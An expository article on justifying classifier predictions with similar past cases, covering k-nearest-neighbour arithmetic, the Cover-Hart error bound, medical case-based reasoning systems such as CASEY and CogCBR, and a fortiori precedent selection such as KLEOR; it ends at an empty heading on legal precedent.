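# Justifying Predictions by Similar Past Cases, and What Neighbour Agreement Says About Trust

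## How nearest-neighbour predictions work and what it means to justify one

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each new case to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a tumour benign or malignant, or an email spam or legitimate. It learns from training data, a collection of past cases with known labels. One way to justify a prediction is to show the past cases most similar to the new one and point out that they have the same label. Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, call this precedent-based explanation. In their example, one drinker tells another that he is over the limit and should not drive, and supports this by comparing him to someone in the news who has just been convicted of drink driving.

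The same past cases can also be used to measure agreement, which is the fraction of them that share the predicted label. If four of the five most similar cases share it, the agreement is four-fifths. Whether high agreement is a good reason to trust the classifier depends on how the program finds the similar cases and what part those cases played in the prediction.

### The nearest-neighbour rule

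The simplest classifier that works from similar cases is k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), which Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed in 1951. It gives a new case, the query, the most common label among the k training cases closest to it. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers*, class the method as "lazy" learning because it has no real training phase and only stores the cases until a query arrives. k-NN is also the simplest form of case-based reasoning (CBR), which solves a new problem by retrieving similar solved ones and reusing or adapting their solutions.

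"Closest" needs a geometry. Each case becomes a point, with its features as coordinates. Two features put the points on a sheet of graph paper; twenty put them in a space that nobody can picture, though the arithmetic is the same. The usual measure is Euclidean distance, the straight line of school geometry. For a query q and a past case x with m features,

d(q, x) = √[(q₁ − x₁)² + … + (qₘ − xₘ)²].

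Using a different formula can change which case is nearer. Cunningham and Delany compare the distances from the point (1, 1) to (5, 1) and (4, 4). The point (5, 1) is 4 away by every formula they consider. The point (4, 4) is 6 away by Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences, and 4.24 away by Euclidean distance. But it is only 3.78 away, and so nearer than (5, 1), if the formula uses cubes and a cube root instead of squares and a square root.

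Units of measurement also matter. Cummins and Bridge used data on 127 people drinking in Dublin pubs on one evening in February 2005. The data recorded each person's weight, gender, hours of drinking, units of alcohol, last meal, and whether a breathalyser put them over or under the limit. A simplified example with invented figures uses only weight and units of alcohol. Weights range from 50 to 110 kg and consumption from 0 to 20 units. Scaling subtracts each feature's minimum and divides by its range, so that both features run from 0 to 1. A query about a person who weighs 80 kg and has drunk 9 units becomes the point (0.50, 0.45).

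| Past case | Weight (kg) | Units | Label | Distance, scaled | Distance, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77 | 10 | over | 0.071 | 3.16 |
| B | 86 | 8 | under | 0.112 | 6.08 |
| C | 74 | 11 | over | 0.141 | 6.32 |
| D | 83 | 6 | under | 0.158 | 4.24 |
| E | 68 | 9 | over | 0.200 | 12.00 |
| F | 81 | 2 | under | 0.350 | 7.07 |

Case A, for instance, scales to (0.45, 0.50). It differs from the query by 0.05 on each feature, so its distance is √(0.0025 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.071. With k = 5, the neighbours are A to E. Three of them were over the limit and two were under, so the prediction is "over".

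Without scaling, differences in kilograms affect the distance far more than differences in units of alcohol. Case E, who drank exactly as much as the query but weighs 12 kg less, is no longer among the five nearest neighbours. Case F, who weighs almost the same as the query but had hardly drunk anything, takes E's place. The count is now three to two for "under".

With k = 1, the program copies the label of A, so a faulty breathalyser reading for that one person would determine the prediction. A larger k reduces the effect of such errors but includes cases less similar to the query. If k equals the number of stored cases, every query receives the most common label. Here k = 6 would produce a tie, which is why odd numbers are preferred when there are two classes. Practitioners usually try several values of k on labelled cases held back from the training data and keep the one with the fewest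 errors. Some versions also give nearer neighbours' votes more weight.

### Why nearby labels carry information

The method has to assume that the neighbours' labels are relevant to the query, because the arithmetic doesn't establish this. It assumes that similar cases tend to have similar labels or, more exactly, that the probability of each label changes little over the distance between the query and its neighbours. Where this holds, a neighbour's label is almost like a random draw from the query's own label probabilities.

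Predictions involve odds because the features rarely determine the label. Among people who weigh 80 kg and have drunk 9 units, perhaps seven in ten are over the limit. Whether a particular person is over depends on what they ate and how fast they drank. The Bayes-optimal classifier always picks the most probable class given the features. It is at least as accurate on average as any other classifier using those features, but it would still be wrong about three in ten of these people.

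Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification*, compared this ideal with the crudest version of k-NN, the one with k = 1. Write R* for the error rate of the Bayes-optimal classifier and R for the error rate that the single-nearest-neighbour rule approaches as the data grow without limit. For two classes,

R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*).

The nearest-neighbour rule's error rate is at most twice the lowest achievable. If the ideal classifier is wrong 10% of the time, copying the nearest neighbour's label is wrong at most 18% of the time. Cover and Hart proved a similar bound for any number of classes.

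At a point where a fraction r of cases carry the less common label, the Bayes-optimal classifier errs with probability r. With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour is almost identical to the query, and its label is drawn independently with the same probabilities. The nearest-neighbour rule errs when its label differs from the query's, which happens with probability r(1 − r) + (1 − r)r = 2r(1 − r). Averaging over all points gives the bound, because the average of r² is never smaller than the square of the average of r.

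For the drinkers above, r is 0.3 and the formula gives 0.42, so a precedent that matches the query on every recorded feature would still have the wrong label 42% of the time. Using more neighbours helps, and *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014) notes that it is common to let k grow with the size of the data. If k grows while its share of the stored cases shrinks towards zero, the error falls to R*, and no number of precedents can lower it further.

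Cover and Hart assumed smoothness in proving the theorem, but Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave two proofs that don't need it, one of them due to Stone. The theorem still applies only to unlimited data. In a real collection, the nearest case is some distance from the query, and the odds may differ there, so *Bounds on the Classification Error of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* adds a term to the bound for finite samples. The theorem also limits only the average error over all queries, not the error on any single query.

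### Neighbours that decide and neighbours that explain

In k-NN, the neighbours are the grounds for the prediction. In the example, if case C were labelled "under" instead of "over", the majority would be "under", and so would the prediction.

Many systems that display similar cases work differently. A neural network, for example, makes the prediction, and a separate program then looks up training cases that resemble the query. The result is a post-hoc explanation, one added after a different model has made the prediction. Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, distinguish this work from research on explaining case-based systems themselves. One version is called "twinning" because it pairs an opaque model with a case-based one. Changing the label of case C in the look-up program would not change the network's answer. Case C may have slightly influenced the network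 during training, along with thousands of other cases, but the network did not produce its output by counting labels among five neighbours.

In plain k-NN with two classes and an odd k, most of the neighbours always share the predicted label, because the prediction is their majority label. With k = 5, at least three neighbours must agree with the prediction. A neural network, however, can predict a label that none of the five neighbours has. Measuring agreement between the network and the neighbours therefore compares two classifiers, the network and an implicit k-NN. High agreement means that they gave the same answer, but both may have learned the same mistake from the same data.

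The two arrangements look alike on a screen, and even a k-NN system may show cases that took no part in the vote. Cummins and Bridge warn that the nearest neighbour is not always the best explanation, so the programs they tested classify a query by its three nearest neighbours and then run a new search for the most persuasive case to display. The new search considers only cases with the predicted label, so it never shows the user a case with a different label.

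### Transparency and justification

People want different things from an explanation. Frode Sørmo, Jörg Cassens and Agnar Aamodt distinguished five goals, which Cummins and Bridge summarise. Transparency explains how the system found its answer. Justification supports the answer and aims to convince the user that it is correct. The other three are relevance (why the system's strategy makes sense), conceptualisation (what its terms mean) and learning (a better grasp of the subject).

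Making a k-NN prediction transparent takes almost no extra work, because the five cases, their distances and the count are the entire computation. When a second program retrieves neighbours after a neural network has answered, those neighbours provide no transparency, because the network did not use them.

The scaled and unscaled calculations for the drinkers are equally transparent, each with five real people and a correct count, but they reach opposite answers. Knowing how the program arrived at "over" is therefore not enough to justify that answer. Justifying it takes some reason to think that this way of measuring similarity tracks what puts people over the limit. Conversely, if drinkers who resemble the query in the respects that matter were over the limit, that is a reason to believe the query is too, however the network reached its answer.

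*Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner* (Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt, 2008) describes a system that recognises situations on a hospital ward by matching them to earlier ones. For transparency, CREEK displays what the new situation and the old one share, such as the same nurse. For justification, it lets the user check why two features count as a match. For example, it rates 10:02 and 10:40 as 95% similar, given a day that runs from 09:50 to 16:10. (The figure comes from storing clock times as whole numbers. In minutes, the gap is a tenth of the day, which would make the similarity 90%.) This gives the user a reason to treat the two situations as alike, but it doesn't establish whether situations alike in this way call for the same answer.

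The definition of justification is also ambiguous, since supporting an answer can differ from convincing someone of it. Cummins and Bridge asked 30 staff and students which of two past cases better convinced them of a prediction, and every prediction they showed was correct. The test measured persuasion, so a case that persuaded people just as well of a wrong prediction would have scored no worse. This is a serious gap for a doctor. *Knowledge-Level Explanation*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example of doctors who are legally responsible for the treatment they give on a system's advice and so need to be convinced that the diagnosis is appropriate.

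A causal account of why the answer holds would be a better justification, where one exists. *Gaining Insight through Case-Based Explanation* recommends similar cases for "weak-theory domains", in which experts can say which way a factor pushes the outcome but not how the factors interact. It also describes a use for disagreement between cases. Case B weighed 6 kg more than the query, drank one unit less and was under the limit. Unless the label is a fluke, the features on which B differs from a similar person who was over the limit must explain their different outcomes.

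### One prediction and the whole classifier

Trust in a classifier usually rests on rates over many cases. The base rate is the share of all cases that belong to a class, such as the proportion of drinkers who are over the limit. Precision is the share of the classifier's "over" predictions that are correct. Recall is the share of people over the limit whom the classifier identifies. Distribution shift is a difference between the training cases and the cases the classifier is used on.

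Two of these can make agreement misleading even when the arithmetic is correct. If nine drinkers in ten were over the limit, five cases picked at random from the files would all be labelled "over" 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so unanimous neighbours would not show that the distance measured anything relevant. If Parliament lowered the limit, some of the right answers would change but the stored labels would not. Researchers have studied milder shifts for decades. Wilson (1972) cites work by Patrick and Fischer on nearest-neighbour rules for training data that contain the classes in the wrong proportions.

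Precision and recall summarise a classifier's overall record but do not identify which predictions were wrong. Neighbours are specific to one query, and five of them are a small sample for judging anything beyond that query. When their labels match the prediction, is that evidence that this prediction is right, that the classifier is reliable, both, or neither?

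## The medical case for showing similar past patients

The main argument for justifying predictions by precedent comes from medicine, where doctors reasoned from earlier patients long before anyone programmed computers to do so. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe a physician who examines a patient and remembers another from two weeks earlier. If important symptoms prompted the memory, rather than something irrelevant like hair colour, the earlier diagnosis and treatment are a sensible starting point. They also cite psychological studies in which beginners used past cases as models and experts relied on them heavily.

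Schmidt and Gierl, in *Case-based Reasoning for Medical Knowledge-based Systems*, argue that the same way of thinking suits a computer program. In their account, a doctor's knowledge combines textbook rules with experience of typical and exceptional patients. That experience is specific to a time and place and changes often. If a program stores it as cases, separately from the rules, adding new cases keeps it up to date. Hospitals already store patient records. Schmidt and Gierl concede that similar problems don't always have similar solutions, but they think the assumption holds in many practical fields.

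The argument most relevant to trust concerns accountability. *Case-Based Explanation for Medical Diagnostic Programs, with an Example from Gynaecology* (Stamper, Todd and Macpherson, 1994) ranks the display of similar, previously diagnosed patients among the most accountable forms of computer assistance. If a program reports only that appendicitis has a probability of 0.8, a doctor has little basis for challenging it. If it displays an earlier patient, the doctor can read the record and reject the comparison because, for example, that patient was taking a drug that slows the pulse or nobody ever confirmed the diagnosis. *Conversational case-based reasoning in medical decision making* (McSherry, 2011) also lists as a benefit that precedents justify a conclusion with actual experience, such as an earlier patient for whom the same solution worked.

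Althoff, Bergmann and colleagues (1998), in *Case-based reasoning for medical decision support tasks*, made this kind of checking a design requirement. Their system, for a toxicology advice centre in Moscow, used 86 attributes, such as pulse, pupil size and the smell of alcohol, to work out which of eight substances had poisoned a patient. It had to answer in less than a minute and justify the answer in a form familiar to physicians, so that they could judge its accuracy. But the intended users included ambulance doctors and other non-toxicologists, who had the least experience to dispute a precedent even though they stood to gain the most from one.

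### The case-based reasoning cycle

Aamodt and Plaza set out the standard account of how a program reasons from cases, as a cycle of four steps. First, the program retrieves one or more past cases similar to the new one. Second, it reuses their solution, changing it where the cases differ in ways that matter. Third, the程序 or its user revises the solution if an expert, a test or the outcome of a treatment shows that it is wrong. Finally, the program retains the new case and its confirmed solution for later searches. General knowledge of the subject can help at any step. Three decades later, *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning* (Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon, 2025) still organises its survey of 101 articles around these four steps.

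Plain k-NN covers only the first two steps, and it reuses labels without changing them. Aamodt and Plaza place such methods at the simple end of the field, where a large number of cases has to make up for the lack of background knowledge. In their account, a typical case has some internal structure and contains richer information than a row of feature values with a class label, and a typical system can modify an old solution to suit a new problem.

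When a program reuses an explanation of how a past patient's symptoms arose, it can keep some parts and replace others to suit the new patient, whereas it can only copy or not copy a label such as "malignant".

### How CASEY handled one patient

CASEY, an early diagnostic program by Phyllis Koton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with explanations of this kind. *Integrating Case-Based and Causal Reasoning* (Koton, 1988) describes how CASEY combined a memory of past patients with an existing expert system, the Heart Failure program. That program's causal model of the heart and circulation recorded which abnormal states cause which others and which findings are evidence for each state. CASEY's output was a causal explanation that linked a patient's findings to states in the model.

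In Koton's worked example, the new patient, Oprah, is a 77-year-old woman with chest pain, breathlessness on exertion, a slow-rising pulse and a heart murmur. CASEY retrieves Mary from its memory, who is 67 and has the same kind of chest pain, breathlessness and murmur. A patient's description typically had about 40 features. CASEY compared all of them but gave more weight to those that had helped explain earlier, similar patients.

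A nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 would now copy Mary's diagnosis and stop. CASEY instead lists ten features on which the two women differ and checks them against the causal model. Some of these differences do not matter, such as the difference in their temperatures, which are both normal.

The electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, is more of a problem. Mary's explanation includes a thickened left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, based on an ECG pattern called left ventricular strain, which Oprah does not have. CASEY therefore searches the model for other findings that count as evidence of thickening, and Oprah has two, a different ECG pattern and an enlarged left ventricle on her chest X-ray. CASEY keeps the thickened ventricle in the explanation and replaces the strain pattern with Oprah's two findings.

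CASEY would have abandoned Mary's case and run the Heart Failure program from scratch if a difference had invalidated the match or if the user had rejected the finished explanation. Once the case is solved, CASEY stores it and increases the weight of the two findings that supported the thickened ventricle, so they count for more in later searches.

Koton contrasts this with systems that have no causal model, where the program transfers the solution of the best match and "hopes for the best". Koton thinks only coincidence would justify expecting such a solution to be valid. That is too strong, since a neighbour's label is informative wherever nearby cases have similar odds. But CASEY checked the explanation against Oprah's own findings and established that they supported it, even though she lacked some of Mary's.

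The reported evidence for CASEY is mainly about speed. Koton (1988), in *Reasoning About Evidence in Causal Explanations*, found that adapting an old explanation produced the same solution as the Heart Failure program with about a hundredth of the effort on average. CASEY therefore also reproduced any mistakes in the program's answers. The program's causal model had known gaps. It could not represent two states jointly causing a third, and it never used a patient's sex as evidence, although sex is related to heart disease. CASEY partly made up for the second gap by looking for patterns across all the features of its stored patients, including those the model ignored.

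### Why many medical programs only retrieve

Few medical systems followed CASEY in adapting old solutions. Schmidt and Gierl call adaptation the bottleneck of the whole approach. Heart patients can differ in so many features that even CASEY's general repair methods could not deal with every difference. In other fields, developers usually write a repair rule for each important difference, but medicine mostly has too many differences for this.

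One response is to leave the adapting to the doctor. Retrieval-only systems show similar cases, and sometimes point out the important differences, but don't propose a solution. Schmidt and Gierl defend this partly by arguing that physicians are interested in similar past cases but want to reason about the current patient themselves.

Their own system for intensive care, ICONS, works this way. The unit's monitoring software printed a daily report on each patient's kidneys with 13 measured and 33 calculated values, which were hard to interpret together. ICONS reduces each day's values to a single state, from normal function to kidney failure, and describes the sequence of states as a set of trends. It then searches for earlier patients with similar trends and shows what happened to them next. Because the same beginning can lead to different outcomes, ICONS divides the stored courses into nine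 groups by their direction over the following three days and retrieves at most one from each group. A doctor may therefore see a patient who recovered next to one who got worse. The programs that Cummins and Bridge tested, by contrast, show only cases with the predicted label.

Another response is to merge patients into prototypes. GS.52 helps diagnose dysmorphic syndromes, in which several physical abnormalities occur together, and a children's hospital in Munich has used it routinely for many years. Each child's record has between 40 and 130 features. For each of about 230 diagnoses, GS.52 combines typical patients into one prototype, which lists at most about 20 features and the percentage of patients who had each. It ranks the prototypes by their similarity to the new child, then applies a few rules for findings that almost prove or rule out a syndrome. In a test on children with trisomy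 21 (Down's syndrome), the correct diagnosis was always among the first ten and usually came first. The prototypes make the comparison manageable, but a doctor who doubts a prototype has no individual patient's record to inspect.

### Letting a statistical method choose the precedents

A program that only retrieves cases and counts their labels depends heavily on how it measures the distance between cases. Stamper, Todd and Macpherson started from the fact that nearest-neighbour diagnosis was often significantly less accurate than other statistical methods. A hospital might therefore have to choose between a method whose answers doctors could inspect and a more accurate one. The researchers tried to avoid this choice by using the more accurate method to define which patients were similar.

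For *The Formal Design and Evaluation of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs*, Todd and Stamper built a database of 1,270 past cases of women with abdominal pain of suspected gynaecological origin, using records from the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford. They wrote exact specifications of the competing programs in one formal notation and evaluated them all on this database.

The statistical method was "independence Bayes", the usual approach to computer diagnosis of abdominal pain at the time. For a diagnosis D and findings f₁ to fₙ, it calculates

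P(D | f₁, …, fₙ) ∝ P(D) × P(f₁ | D) × … × P(fₙ | D).

The first term on the right is the base rate of the diagnosis, and each of the others is the share of patients with that diagnosis who have a particular finding. Multiplying them assumes that, among patients with the same diagnosis, having one finding doesn't change the chance of having another.

The comparison was with Hamming distance, the number of findings on which two patients differ, so a mismatch on nausea counts as much as a mismatch on a missed period. Bayes' theorem can supply better weights. The following calculation is a simplified illustration with invented figures, not the study's own formula. Suppose that 80% of women with an ectopic pregnancy have missed a period, against 20% of women with a pelvic infection. A missed period then multiplies the odds of ectopic pregnancy by 4 (0.8/0.2), and its absence multiplies them by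 0.25 (0.2/0.8), so two patients who differ on this finding differ in their odds by a factor of 16. If nausea occurs in 50% of the first group and 40% of the second, a mismatch on nausea changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Taking natural logarithms, so that the effects of several findings can be added, gives 2.77 for the missed period and 0.41 for nausea, which means that a mismatch on the missed period counts nearly seven times as much.

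Stamper, Todd and Macpherson derived a distance from Bayes' theorem that significantly improved nearest-neighbour diagnosis, making it as accurate as the Bayesian method itself. The new distance also matched the clinical notion of similarity as well as Hamming distance did, so accuracy improved without making the precedents look stranger. But Hamming distance is a modest standard because it ignores how important each finding is, so equalling it does not show how well the new distance matched clinical judgement.

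A companion study, *The Relative Accuracy of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs* (Todd and Stamper, 1994), used the 1,270 cases to compare methods ranging from purely statistical to knowledge-based. Allowing for interactions between findings brought no significant improvement, whether the program learned the interactions from data or relied on medical knowledge. Todd and Stamper concluded that independence Bayes was close to the best possible for this problem. Nearest neighbours with the new distance were at least as accurate, and Todd and Stamper recommended this method for clinical use because it was more accountable.

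Neighbours chosen with the help of Bayes' theorem could match or beat the theorem itself, possibly because they contribute real outcomes. For example, if two findings usually occur together, independence Bayes counts nearly the same evidence twice and may give a probability of 95%. If only 80% of past patients with both findings had the diagnosis, a count of neighbours would reflect that.

The recommendation depends on equal accuracy. If the neighbours had been clearly less accurate, a doctor would have had to weigh the benefit of an answer that can be inspected against additional wrong diagnoses. The study also gives little support for building a causal model just to improve accuracy, at least for abdominal pain. It is less relevant to CASEY, which was designed to explain how a patient's findings arose, because a comparison of diagnostic accuracy does not measure the quality of explanations.

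### Using the trained model as the distance

In 1999, Rich Caruana and colleagues extended the idea to models that do not work from cases. They proposed using the trained model itself to measure the distance between cases, so that a program could explain a prediction by retrieving the training cases that the model treats most like the query.

A neural network passes the features of a case through one or more layers of hidden units before producing an answer. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, adds them up and converts the sum into another number, its activation. A network with 20 hidden units represents each patient as a list of 20 activations. The program computes these lists for the query and all the training patients, then measures distances between the lists instead of between the original features.

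Suppose a network has two hidden units. The query's activations are (0.9, 0.2), patient A's are (0.8, 0.3) and patient B's are (0.1, 0.9). By Euclidean distance, A is 0.14 from the query and B is 1.06 away, so the program displays A. It could do so even if B resembled the query more closely on the original features. If the network had learned that hair colour has no bearing on the diagnosis, the weights on hair colour would be close to zero, and a difference in it would barely affect the distance. But if the network had learned to rely on something irrelevant, such as which machine took the X-ray, patients from the same machine would have similar activations, and the program would present them as precedents.

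The method is simpler with a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of tests, such as whether the pulse is above 100, until each case reaches an end point, or leaf. The most similar training cases are those in the same leaf as the query. Retrieving them addresses an earlier complaint by Althoff and colleagues that a decision tree, once built, makes no use of the individual cases behind it. But leaf membership can't be used to rank these cases, because they all had the same results on the tree's tests.

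In an ordinary decision tree, the training cases at a leaf determine the tree's prediction. If 17 of the 20 patients at a leaf had cancer, the tree predicts cancer because of them, so displaying them shows the reason for the prediction, as it does in k-NN. A neural network's nearest patients by activation are still a post-hoc explanation, though they do show which past patients the network represents similarly.

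In both versions, the model helps determine which past cases are shown. For the tree, 17 of the leaf's 20 cases agree with the prediction. The tree would normally report that same fraction as its probability, so the agreement adds no information. For the network, agreement shows that it groups the query with patients who mostly had the predicted diagnosis. This is some evidence for the prediction because doctors made those diagnoses, but it isn't fully independent evidence because the network helped select the cases.

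There was little evidence for the method in 1999. Caruana and colleagues sketched it and recommended it for medicine because clinical training makes doctors skilled at interpreting cases. This is a reason to show doctors patients rather than weights, but it doesn't show that a doctor would consider a network's nearest patients similar. Stamper, Todd and Macpherson had at least compared their distance measure with clinical judgement. Later researchers have developed many other learned distances.

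### Recent clinical systems

More recent systems put agreement among neighbours to practical use. McSherry's program, CBR-Confirm, asks about the patient one question at a time instead of starting with a complete description. It chooses each question to confirm the most common diagnosis among the closest cases, and it usually stops when all of those cases have the same diagnosis.

McSherry illustrates the method with a small collection of 24 spectacle wearers, 15 of whom should not wear contact lenses. The first question is about tear production. If the answer is "reduced", the closest cases are the 12 people with reduced tear production. None of them should wear contact lenses, so the program advises against lenses after a single question. If the answer is "normal", the 12 closest cases do not all have the same diagnosis, so the questions continue. The user can ask why a question matters,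 and the program explains which diagnosis an answer would help to confirm or rule out.

On medical datasets, McSherry found that the method needed only some of the available features, so patients might be spared some tests. It was 86.5% accurate on a set of lymph-node images using 42% of the features on average, and 84.3% accurate on a set of heart scans using 51%. Unanimous neighbours are a convenient point at which to stop asking questions, but the remaining errors show that they don't guarantee a correct answer.

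Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CogCBR*, apply all four steps of the cycle to screening for Parkinson's disease. They point out that most medical systems in use still stop after the retrieve and reuse steps. In their study, 66 people with Parkinson's disease and 49 healthy people of similar age walked at their own pace in insoles with eight pressure sensors under each foot. The software turns each recording into 41 features, such as walking speed, variation between strides and differences between left and right.

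CogCBR first selects the features that are most informative about the diagnosis. It then weights them by their importance in a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote, and finds the person's nearest neighbours in the weighted space. As in the gynaecology study, a separate statistical method determines which differences matter. CogCBR calculates a probability of disease from a vote among the neighbours, in which closer ones count for more. A clinician can see these neighbours and the features that made them similar.

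CogCBR differs most from CASEY in the revise step, where it measures how evenly the vote is split and refers the least certain cases to a specialist instead of repairing the diagnosis. The retain step then adds a new case only if a specialist or a later clinical visit has confirmed the label. In a simulation where new patients arrived over time, this rule avoided the build-up of wrong labels that occurred when the program learned from its own unverified predictions.

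Without referrals, CogCBR was 80.0% accurate, making 23 errors among 115 people. When it kept only the 68.7% of predictions in which it was most confident, accuracy on those rose to 87.3%. It kept 79 predictions, of which 10 were wrong, and referred 36, of which 13 were wrong. The referred predictions were therefore riskier, with an error rate of 36% compared with 13% for those it kept. However, 10 of the 23 errors were among the confident predictions, which no specialist would have reviewed.

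Liu and colleagues also report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. CogCBR scored 0.861, which was not significantly different from the best of the 16 other methods they tried. As in Oxford, the case for using neighbours was that they offered something to inspect without reducing accuracy.

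CogCBR reached an AUC of 0.902 on a second group of people. In a harder test, which used cases from the first dataset as precedents for people in the second, it did no better than the strongest conventional method. All the people with Parkinson's disease in the main study had an established diagnosis, so Liu and colleagues describe the results as evidence about recognising known disease. They leave early detection, where a doctor would have most use for a similar past patient, to future studies.

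## What makes a past case a good precedent

CogCBR, like most retrieval programs, shows clinicians the people nearest to the patient, but the nearest case can be a weak reason to accept a prediction. In the earlier example with invented figures, k-NN predicted "over the limit" for a person who weighed 80 kg and had drunk 9 units of alcohol. The nearest past case, A, weighed 77 kg, had drunk 10 units and was over. The drinker could object that A was lighter and had drunk more, so A's result doesn't show that someone heavier who drank less would also be over. C was also lighter and had drunk more, and E had drunk the same amount but was 12 kg lighter. All three votes for "over" therefore came from people with stronger grounds for that label than the drinker.

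Suppose the files also contain G, who weighed 84 kg, had drunk 8 units and was over the limit. G is slightly further from the query than A (0.083 against 0.071 on the scaled features), but it is the better precedent because if 8 units put a heavier person over the limit, 9 units should do the same to a lighter one. Lawyers and logicians call this an a fortiori argument. An a fortiori case is a past case that had weaker grounds for a label than the query has but still received that label. It lies between the query and the decision boundary, the line or surface where the prediction changes from one label to the other. A past case identical to the query would be just as good, but few files contain one.

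### Finding a fortiori cases

In 2004, Dónal Doyle, Pádraig Cunningham and colleagues published a method for finding such cases, called explanation-oriented retrieval. As Cummins and Bridge describe it, the program first classifies the query in the usual way. It then scores every past case with the predicted label for its usefulness as an explanation, using curves that an expert has drawn in advance, one for each feature. If the prediction is "over", the curve for alcohol gives high scores to people who drank less than the person in the query, declining gently as the gap widens, and low scores to people who drank more. If the prediction is "under", the curve does the reverse. The program displays the case with the highest weighted average across the features. In a small test, an expert preferred this case to the nearest neighbour eight times out of nine. In the remaining comparison, the nearest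 neighbour was identical to the query.

Doyle, Cunningham and a colleague later applied the method to bronchiolitis, a lung infection that mostly affects babies. Doctors must decide whether to admit the child to hospital. Younger babies are generally at greater risk, so an older baby who was admitted is an a fortiori case for admitting a younger one with similar findings. But the experts wanted the score for age to fall more sharply than the score for alcohol as the gap widened. A doctor might reasonably object that a two-year-old is too different from a four-month-old to compare, even though, on age alone, admitting the older child would be a very strong precedent for admitting the younger. An a fortiori case must still be similar to the query, and experts must decide how similar for each feature.

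This takes work because the method needs a separate curve for each combination of feature and label, so the Dublin drinking data, with five features and two labels, would need ten. KLEOR, which Cummins and Bridge developed, avoids the curves by using the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest training case whose label differs from the prediction. The boundary should lie between this case and the query. The simplest version of KLEOR therefore looks at the cases that have the predicted label and displays the one most similar to the nearest unlike neighbour. In the example, the nearest unlike neighbour is B, who weighed 86 kg, had drunk 8 units and was under the limit. G is the person over the limit who is most similar to B, so the program displays G.

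The case closest to the nearest unlike neighbour may be on the far side of it from the query. A stricter version of KLEOR therefore requires the displayed case to be more similar to the query than the nearest unlike neighbour is. Another version looks for cases with as many feature values as possible between those of the query and the nearest unlike neighbour. In 4,200 test classifications, the three versions found no suitable case 20%, 41% and 24% of the time, and used the nearest neighbour with the predicted label instead. They chose the same case as the expert curves only 4% to 6% of the time, although both methods were designed to find cases near the boundary. There can be many such cases, and the idea of an a fortiori precedent doesn't determine which one to show.

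Searching near the boundary can also retrieve mislabelled cases. A mislabelled case often sits among cases of the other class, where it looks like an unusually strong a fortiori precedent. Cummins and Bridge warn that KLEOR is especially likely to pick such cases because it selects the most marginal case available.

### Features that support or oppose the conclusion

Similarity measures usually count every match between two cases in the precedent's favour. McSherry (2004), in *Explaining the Pros and Cons of Conclusions in CBR*, pointed out that a shared feature may actually count against the conclusion. CBR-Confirm, the later program that asks about a patient one question at a time, uses a measure that makes this visible. For a feature value v and a label c, McSherry defines its discriminating power as

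d(v, c) = [P(v | c) − P(v | not c)] / (number of values the feature can take).

The first probability is the share of cases with the label that have the feature value, and the second is the share among the other cases. A negative result means the value is more common among cases with other labels.

In the collection of 24 spectacle wearers, 12 of the 15 people who should not wear contact lenses have reduced tear production, compared with none of the 9 who can. The discriminating power of reduced tear production in favour of "no lenses" is therefore (0.8 − 0)/2 = 0.40. Normal tear production occurs in 3 of the 15 and all of the 9, so its discriminating power is (0.2 − 1)/2 = −0.40. Suppose a program advises someone with normal tear production against lenses, and supports this by citing an earlier person who also had normal tear production and received the same advice. The match makes the two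 people more similar, but by itself it is a reason to doubt the advice, because 9 of the 12 people with normal tear production can wear lenses.

The match on tear production is still useful, because the user can't dismiss the precedent by saying the earlier person's eyes were drier. That person also had normal tear production, and lenses were unsuitable anyway. But the reason for advising against lenses has to come from another feature.

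Some differences between a precedent and the query can also support the prediction while others weaken it. Cummins and Bridge give the example of a precedent who was over the limit despite weighing more and drinking less than the query, but who had eaten a smaller meal. The first two differences strengthen the argument that the query is over the limit, and the third weakens it because food slows the absorption of alcohol. The more features a case has, the harder it is to find a precedent without any opposing differences. Cummins and Bridge suggest marking which features support the prediction and which oppose it, and explaining why the opposing ones don't change the answer.

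Nugent and Cunningham (2005) regard actual training cases as powerful evidence for a prediction, but Plaza, Armengol and Ontañón (2005) report that Nugent and Cunningham also propose explaining how much each feature value contributed. One reason is that a program may use expert knowledge to choose a precedent for a user who lacks it. *Gaining Insight through Case-Based Explanation* raises this problem and describes a system that supports the displayed case by fitting a logistic regression, a formula that estimates probabilities from weighted features. Someone who doesn't know that body weight affects blood alcohol could then see why it matters that G was heavier.

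### What the nearest unlike neighbour adds

A program that searches only among cases with the predicted label can't find evidence against the prediction. Also showing the nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar case with a different label, would fill this gap, but how much that case counts against the prediction depends on the direction of its differences from the new case as well as their size.

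B was heavier than the query and had drunk less, so B's result is compatible with the query being over. Their similarity also suggests that the boundary is close. Now suppose that the nearest unlike neighbour had instead weighed 78 kg, drunk 10 units and been under. Both features would favour "over" more strongly for this person than for the query, so this person would be an a fortiori case for labelling the query "under". A display that gave only the distance and the label would make the two people look like the same kind of evidence.

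When more than one neighbour votes, an unlike case can lie right next to the query and still be outvoted. Such a case doesn't show where the boundary is, so KLEOR ignores any unlike case that is closer to the nearest like-labelled case than the query is. This rule makes sense for choosing an a fortiori precedent, but it may skip a case that a sceptical user would want to see. Cummins and Bridge suggest showing precedents for each label when the vote is close, because an explanation that hides the uncertainty would be misleading and sometimes dangerous.

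### How precedents bind in law

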